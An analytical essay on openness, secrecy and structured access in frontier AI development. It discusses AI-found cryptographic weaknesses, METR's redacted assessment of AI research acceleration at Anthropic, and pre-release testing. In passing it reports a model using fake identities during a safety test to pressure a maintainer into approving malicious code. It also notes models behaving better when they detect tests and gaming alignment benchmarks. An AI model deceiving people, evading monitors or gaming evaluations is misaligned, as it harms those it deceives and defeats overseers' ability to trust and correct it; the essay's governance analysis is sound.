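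*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (Reddel, 2020), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, raises the opposite possibility, that developers might want to become less open and find that they can't. It describes openness along eleven dimensions, five of them technical, such as source code and development tools, and six strategic, such as an organisation's goals and the timing of its releases. A configuration is a position on all eleven. In the thesis's model, the field moves from one configuration to another over time, with a bias towards openness. The only lock-in, a state that is very hard to leave, is the configuration in which everything is as open as possible.

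A familiar example of this kind of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep using because everybody has learned it. To avoid the lock-in, Reddel recommends being as open as possible about safety techniques, goals and the membership of ethics boards, and as closed as possible about science, code, data and tools.

Events since 2020 count against the model's main prediction. OpenAI had become much more secretive by the time of its GPT-4 report in 2023, and other companies followed, so a culture of openness turned out to be fairly easy to abandon. The lock-in is still real for individual discoveries, because no one can make rivals forget a method that OpenAI has already described.

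### Which of Bostrom's assumptions still hold

In 2017, one more paper added little to the large amount of research already public. Leading laboratories no longer publish most of what they know, so competitors would now learn much more from a full account of how Anthropic trained its latest model.

The race is still close. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, so the public could catch up with a closed laboratory that spent six months on safety work, as in the example. Unreleased models might give the laboratory a longer lead, but secrecy has clearly provided less slack than Bostrom's argument might lead one to hope. Openness about methods could make the race even closer, although those with the most chips would keep their advantage.

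Openness about capabilities has changed the most, because laboratories have begun to use it to make a pause easier. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

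Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He agreed that laboratories should share such measures, but warned that limiting this measure alone would push them to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Anthropic would also measure models' final abilities, their ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI research they carry out. Neither company had to explain its training methods to have this discussion.

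### When publication helps attackers

Bostrom's argument is about races between developers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others stop them.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the idea anyway and whether they have the skill to apply it. The same factors matter for defenders, who also need a solution to exist, enough people working on it, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Publishing a flaw in a program usually helps defenders because the developer can write and distribute a fix. Publishing a better way to fake voices may not, since no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against simply copying the norms of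 computer security, where disclosure has a good reputation.

A more efficient training method fits those norms even less well, because it contains no flaw to repair and a hospital and a criminal could both use it. Whether to publish it depends on who has enough computing power to use it and what they would build.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Encryption is a harder case, because a repair exists but takes years to install. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The case for publishing these attacks was strong by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, because designers could learn from them but criminals could not use them against any system in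 use.

In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers another result about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how rumours spread before publication and how a website for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group added to them. When Anthropic published, the group reported that the new attack needed more computing than known attacks and that no standard in use was broken in practice.

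The companies handled another discovery very differently. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster, and mentioned that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the new American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

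The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They also restricted access to the findings and promised to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said whether the findings merely weaken some assumptions or break an algorithm completely.

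Coordinated disclosure is a standard procedure in computer security in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the program's maker privately and publishes later. The December case followed only part of this procedure.

| | An ordinary software flaw | The lattice result | The withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The program's maker | Several cryptographers | The US government |
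| Repair | An update from the maker | None needed for now | A move to different mathematics, across the internet |
| Public check | Anyone, after publication | A named group of cryptographers | Official confirmation, without the details |
| Publication of details | After the repair or a deadline, often 90 days | Yes | No date given |

Some of the differences are reasonable. No single company maintains the internet's cryptography, so the laboratories had no obvious company to notify, and 90 days is far too short to replace that cryptography. A late repair also can't protect messages that have already been intercepted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt when they can. A medical record intercepted in 2026 will be exposed if the method comes out in 2030, even if the hospital has changed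 its encryption by then.

The choice of recipient is easier to question. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. In this case it urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which works against keeping such an advantage. But a patient in Brazil has only the word of two American companies and several governments that the agency has no other use for the findings.

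### Whether the public could deliberate about it

People had enough information to make one practical decision. A hospital knew that it should speed up its move to post-quantum encryption, and it didn't need the mathematics to do so. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older encryption families, needed replacing.

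It did need to know how urgent the matter was, and the signals conflicted. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials pressed for speed while saying there was no immediate threat. A hospital choosing between replacing its encryption this year and buying a scanner can't weigh the two without some idea of the danger.

The companies disclosed that they had told the American government first, so the public could also discuss whether they should have. It couldn't judge whether they were right to withhold everything else. That depends on how serious the weaknesses are, how easily others could find them and how long the repair will take for people with the oldest equipment, and outsiders can assess only the last of these.

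Meanwhile, people guessed at the missing information. Johnson describes fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some of the early alarm seems to have come from misreading a computer scientist's prediction, as the blogger Zvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). Knodel blames impatience and hype, and concludes that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". That is persuasive for the lattice result, where waiting a few days gave people the papers and an independent assessment. It is less persuasive for the December findings, because nobody has promised that either will follow. The companies could have named independent reviewers, stated the conditions for publishing and set a date to reconsider without helping an attacker.

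### The case against secrecy

Secrecy about methods can hide safety failures. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a cheap way to train models also teaches them to conceal their reasoning. If it says nothing, a rival may adopt the same method without noticing the problem. Publishing everything would warn the rival but also advertise the cheap method. The laboratory could instead describe the failure and how to detect it, leaving out the details that make the method efficient, though sometimes a warning will be useless without them.

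Outsiders can also learn a lot from results alone. After Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's measure of prediction error had been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than the 0.022 a year of the preceding years. Governments would want to know about such an acceleration, and nobody outside OpenAI could have measured it a week earlier. Its meaning is still disputed, because improvement in models' measured abilities did not accelerate as much. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

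Another reply is that secrets don't last. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models within only a few months, and Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. The joint statement concedes that others besides American laboratories do such research. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography strengthens it, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

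This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the results. Two of the world's richest laboratories found the same thing, which shows that a third might too, but not that a criminal gang could. Secrecy can't replace repairs, because others may rediscover the results, but a delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it, as the earlier example of software repairs showed.

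The hardest problem is that the company deciding what is too dangerous to publish often profits from keeping it secret. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details about GPT-4, and readers could not tell how much each mattered. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because publishing it could help other developers move faster. A company could give that reason out of concern for safety or to protect its profits.

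The cryptography findings are less suspicious in this respect, since neither company sells code-breaking and both publicised a danger their own models had revealed. Anthropic's openness in July also suggests that it doesn't habitually hide such results. But the companies also had a stake in this case. Johnson reports that they used the statement to oppose restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies, and the public had to assess their case without seeing the findings.

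Outsiders can sometimes check a result without trusting whoever found it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify because, although a computer can check a formal proof, experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. For either check, the finder has to share the code or the proof with at least one other person.

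### What leading laboratories still publish

Most of the recent evidence on how much laboratories publish about their methods is impressionistic. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's measurements as "rare transparency" from a closed laboratory, and Kaplan also remarked that laboratories rarely share such data, but neither counted publications. The transparency index measures disclosure more systematically, but its questions changed so much between 2024 and 2025 that its results can't be used to measure how quickly publication of methods is declining.

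The change is selective. Anthropic releases papers on cryptography and tools for interpreting models, and Chinese developers of open-weight models still describe some of their training methods. The leading closed laboratories seldom publish how they build their best models. Even the measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how fast their models improved but not how the companies improved them.

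Kaplan described Anthropic's disclosure as a response in kind to OpenAI's. A laboratory that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, which may explain why such disclosures are rare and why one followed another within two weeks. Davidson wants AI companies to go further and publish data on how their efficiency gains vary with the size of a training run, so that outsiders can judge whether AI that improves AI could set off a runaway acceleration. The companies could report those figures without describing their techniques.

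## Access for some people or to some parts

Davidson's proposal would give everyone a set of figures but let the companies keep their techniques secret. This is a form of partial access, which gives some people, or everyone, access to only some parts of a system. Other forms range from lending a model to a few researchers to letting outsiders work inside a company for months. In every form, some people have to rely on what others tell them.

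### Staged release and access through an interface

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and to everyone later, or publishes weaker versions before stronger ones. In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over about nine months, from smallest to largest. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing its weights. Early users learn what the model can do while the developer can still change it. Once the weights are public, anyone can check what those users reported.

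Staged release fails if the early users' findings can't delay the next stage, which is likely when the developer has fixed the date in advance. It would be better to begin the next stage only when a condition is met, such as browser makers having repaired the flaws that early users found. But a developer whose rival is about to release a similar model will be tempted to skip the condition, and nobody can reverse the last stage.

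Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own machines indefinitely and gives outsiders an interface that limits what they can do with it. The interface may be only a chat window, or it could include the text-completion and prefilling tools that did well in AuditBench. It could also let researchers submit a program that reads the model's activations and returns only the results. An expert working for the hospital's doctors could use such an interface to test the vendor's system on thousands of invented patients without having a copy of it.

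A second team with the same access can repeat the work, but the developer controls the conditions. It can read every question and learn what the researchers suspect. It can also replace the model between tests, so researchers who find that a bias has disappeared can't tell whether the developer fixed it or they made a mistake the first time. If the developer dislikes their findings, it can close their account. A contract could prevent much of this by requiring the developer to keep each tested version available and forbidding it to end access because of the results. The researchers still couldn't see the training data or the owner's aims.

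### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Some questions are about the company more than the model. On 5 November 2026, METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Nobody could have found this out by questioning Claude.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave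 it free use of AI models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

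METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If the old rate of progress counts as 1 and the new rate as 2, that guess implies that Anthropic's rate would have reached only 1.2 without AI.

An outsider can also compare what a company publishes with what it writes internally. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

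The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI has dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

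Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR had obtained the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

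Anthropic also withdrew midway from one planned check, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That comparison would have been good evidence of Anthropic's priorities, and a single percentage seems unlikely to have helped a rival train better models.

### What a reader may reasonably believe

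For a member of the public, the redacted parts of the argument are testimony. Testimony should change people's minds to the extent that a witness is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Anthropic's progress has doubled. The reader thinks METR would report a doubling in 80 per cent of the cases where it had happened and 20 per cent of those where it hadn't. After reading the assessment, the reader's confidence should be

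(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

If the reader thinks METR would make the same report in 60 per cent of cases without a doubling, the reader's confidence rises only to 57 per cent.

METR's record supports the more favourable assumption. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In the November assessment, METR listed ways in which it could be wrong and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR also acknowledged that companies might later deny it access if it criticised redactions. The assessment's main finding may also have been welcome to Anthropic. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to investors, who tend to like fast progress.

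Readers can check part of the result without METR. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump and then a return to the old rate of progress, and that a lasting acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4.

Readers can therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, and treat a doubling as the best available estimate. The 80 per cent figure deserves much less confidence, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The published text also gives readers little basis for predicting when AI might improve itself without human help, since it contains no forecasts for future models.

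In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

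Six weeks before the November assessment came out, Cotra (2026) had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Under that standard, outsiders may have to trust that assessors are not lying, but they should see enough evidence to form their own view of difficult scientific questions, which also lets them tell competent assessors from ones who are too friendly to the company. The assessment fell short of this where it mattered most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came much closer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR noted few redactions that affected its conclusions. The report covered AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies, and information about this is probably less useful to a rival than details of training.

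### Telling officials in confidence

A company can share information with officials that it won't publish. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to report serious safety incidents to officials. Officials may be able to act on what they learn, which researchers usually can't. But the public can judge only what the officials do, and may never hear of a problem the officials ignored.

Where no law compels disclosure, the company can refuse. The chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for METR's assessment without redactions. Anthropic declined on 4 December, again because publication could help other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that an argument against publishing the material does not justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence,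 and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's reply is good. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so the evidence could help Anthropic's rivals only if somebody leaked it. The risk of a leak grows with each reader, but Anthropic had already accepted some of that risk by giving METR access. The committee would still have trouble using the evidence, because its members would need experts to interpret the measurements and couldn't tell voters what had persuaded them. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full assessment. Anthropic would then be legally required to share it, but members of Congress would have the same trouble using it.

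### Testing before release

Governments can also learn about a model by testing it themselves or by requiring someone else to test it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a developer can still release a general-purpose model without government approval.

Outside testing of AI models in the United States depends mostly on developers' agreement. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. CAISI tests models for the government. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, because a developer can comply by reporting that none took place.

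The EU has stronger powers. Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access, run its own evaluations, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It will often use these powers after release, because developers do the earlier testing themselves.

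Britain's AISI depends on developers to give it their models. Its work shows that testers need secure equipment as well as access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities during an AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

A second institute can check a result by repeating the test, but a test that finds no failures proves little about rare ones. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail hundreds of times daily. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Passing tests for hacking and biological weapons also doesn't show that a model treats insured and uninsured patients alike.

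Testing may also need to start before release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public gets them. Anthropic's employees were using some of the unreleased models that the November study covered, and such models can help build the next generation. A law requiring testing before wide internal use would cover this period, although regulators would find such use harder to detect than a public launch.

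### Publishing safety methods only

A developer could instead give everyone access to one kind of knowledge. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post, proposes that governments publish the methods and tests that make AI controllable but keep secret the methods that make it powerful. It addresses governments because its author expects them to take over the most advanced projects and thinks a pause covering only private laboratories would shift power to secret state programmes.

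Suppose the United States discovers a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, a rival country's system remains as likely to escape control as before, and Americans might also suffer if it did. If it publishes the method, the rival's system becomes safer and the United States keeps whatever lead it had in building powerful models.

This is persuasive for a method that only detects deception, and Bostrom also favoured openness about safety techniques. But the post goes too far in claiming that publication brings no strategic disadvantage. It concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both safety and ability, and suggests removing the details that help with ability or, if that is impossible, accepting a small disadvantage. Somebody then has to decide which details of each method to publish. The post gives this job to an independent standards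 body, which would have to rely heavily on the developers' own engineers to understand what a detail reveals.

Publishing the tests in full creates another problem, because developers can train their models to pass them. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Some test questions would therefore have to stay secret, and an outside body would have to administer them.

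Another hope expressed in the post is that openness about alignment will make AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. That is doubtful, because a technique that makes a system obey its operator works for any operator. A dictator could use it to build surveillance software that never refuses an order. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the proposal would spread direct alignment without necessarily spreading social alignment. Its demand that developers disclose alignment failures would help stakeholders more, because stakeholders can use that information whoever controls the system.

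### Regulated source

A model called regulated source would restrict who gets access rather than which knowledge is shared. A public body would set standards for organisations that want to develop or use certain kinds of AI. Any organisation that met the standards would have to share its code and other knowledge with the other members, and would receive theirs in return. The aim is to keep careless or malicious people from getting dangerous abilities without reserving those abilities for a few companies. Companies would also have less reason to race, because a lead over other members would be worth less.

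Supporters of the proposal compare the public body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But the agency can't order a company to share its inventions, so the public body would have to be much stronger than the agency.

Critics object that regulated source would concentrate power more than secrecy does. Anyone may now build a closed system, but under regulated source a developer would need permission, and some see little difference between this and nationalisation. Supporters reply that the body could include academics and civil society groups as well as governments, and that every qualified organisation would get more knowledge than it has now. Which side is right depends on the standards organisations must meet to qualify. If only the three largest companies could meet them, the system would protect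 those companies from competition.

Admitting more members, however, makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the shared code in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 14 per cent with three members and 64 per cent with twenty. Companies might also invest less in research that they had to share.

The people a system affects would gain little from the basic version, because groups that represent them, such as tenants' unions, are unlikely to qualify as AI developers. The body could fix this by creating a second kind of membership for experts chosen by patients, tenants or workers. Those experts would be allowed to inspect the shared material and report their findings, but not to pass on the code.

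### Assessors who depend on the company

Under most of these arrangements, the developer chooses who sees its secrets and is unlikely to choose its harshest critic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

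An assessor that depends on the company it assesses can be useless without lying. It might stop pressing for a document the company is reluctant to show, or describe an alarming result mildly so that the company will invite it back.

Independent funding removes one source of dependence. METR is funded by donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own its shares. But donors can have interests in AI too, and even a well-funded assessor still needs access to the company. Anthropic has given METR generous access, though this remains the company's decision. Since October, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

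A legal right of access would change that. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for being difficult. A law could require developers to admit assessors chosen by a regulator or an elected panel of stakeholders. Regulators can also become too close to an industry, particularly when few people have the necessary skills. METR, for instance, works with AI companies and also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Appointing rival assessors, or replacing them every few years, would make it harder for one friendly team to set the standard.

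Publication by default would address the problem of redactions by having an assessor publish all its evidence except the passages that a judge or regulator agreed to withhold. The assessor would also say where something was missing. Anthropic decided alone what to withhold. An outside referee could have asked whether each figure would help a rival or only embarrass the company.

Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but the public did learn from METR that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its August statement. A legal right to access and an independent referee would make such discoveries depend less on the company's goodwill.

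### The least access for each need

The table below gives the least access that could be enough for each purpose, assuming the people who get it are competent and honest.

| What people want to do | Least access that could be enough | What they need besides access |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a company's claim | One independent assessor sees the evidence for that claim and publishes the result | A claim precise enough to be proved false |
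| Find hidden aims | Several investigators can test the model freely and inspect its training data, rewards and instructions | Legal protection for employees who speak up, since audits can miss a well-hidden aim |
| Contest a decision | The person affected learns which facts and rules decided the case, and who is responsible | Someone with the power to reverse the decision |
| Judge whether a system is acceptable | Everyone affected can learn its purpose, its error rates for different groups and the main trade-offs | Experts who disagree, and a discussion in which the developer has to answer |
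| Change one's own copy | The user has the weights and a licence to modify them | Computing power and people who can retrain a model |
| Change the system that others run | Those affected know enough about its effects and rewards to say what should change | A contract, a law or a shared body that binds the operator |
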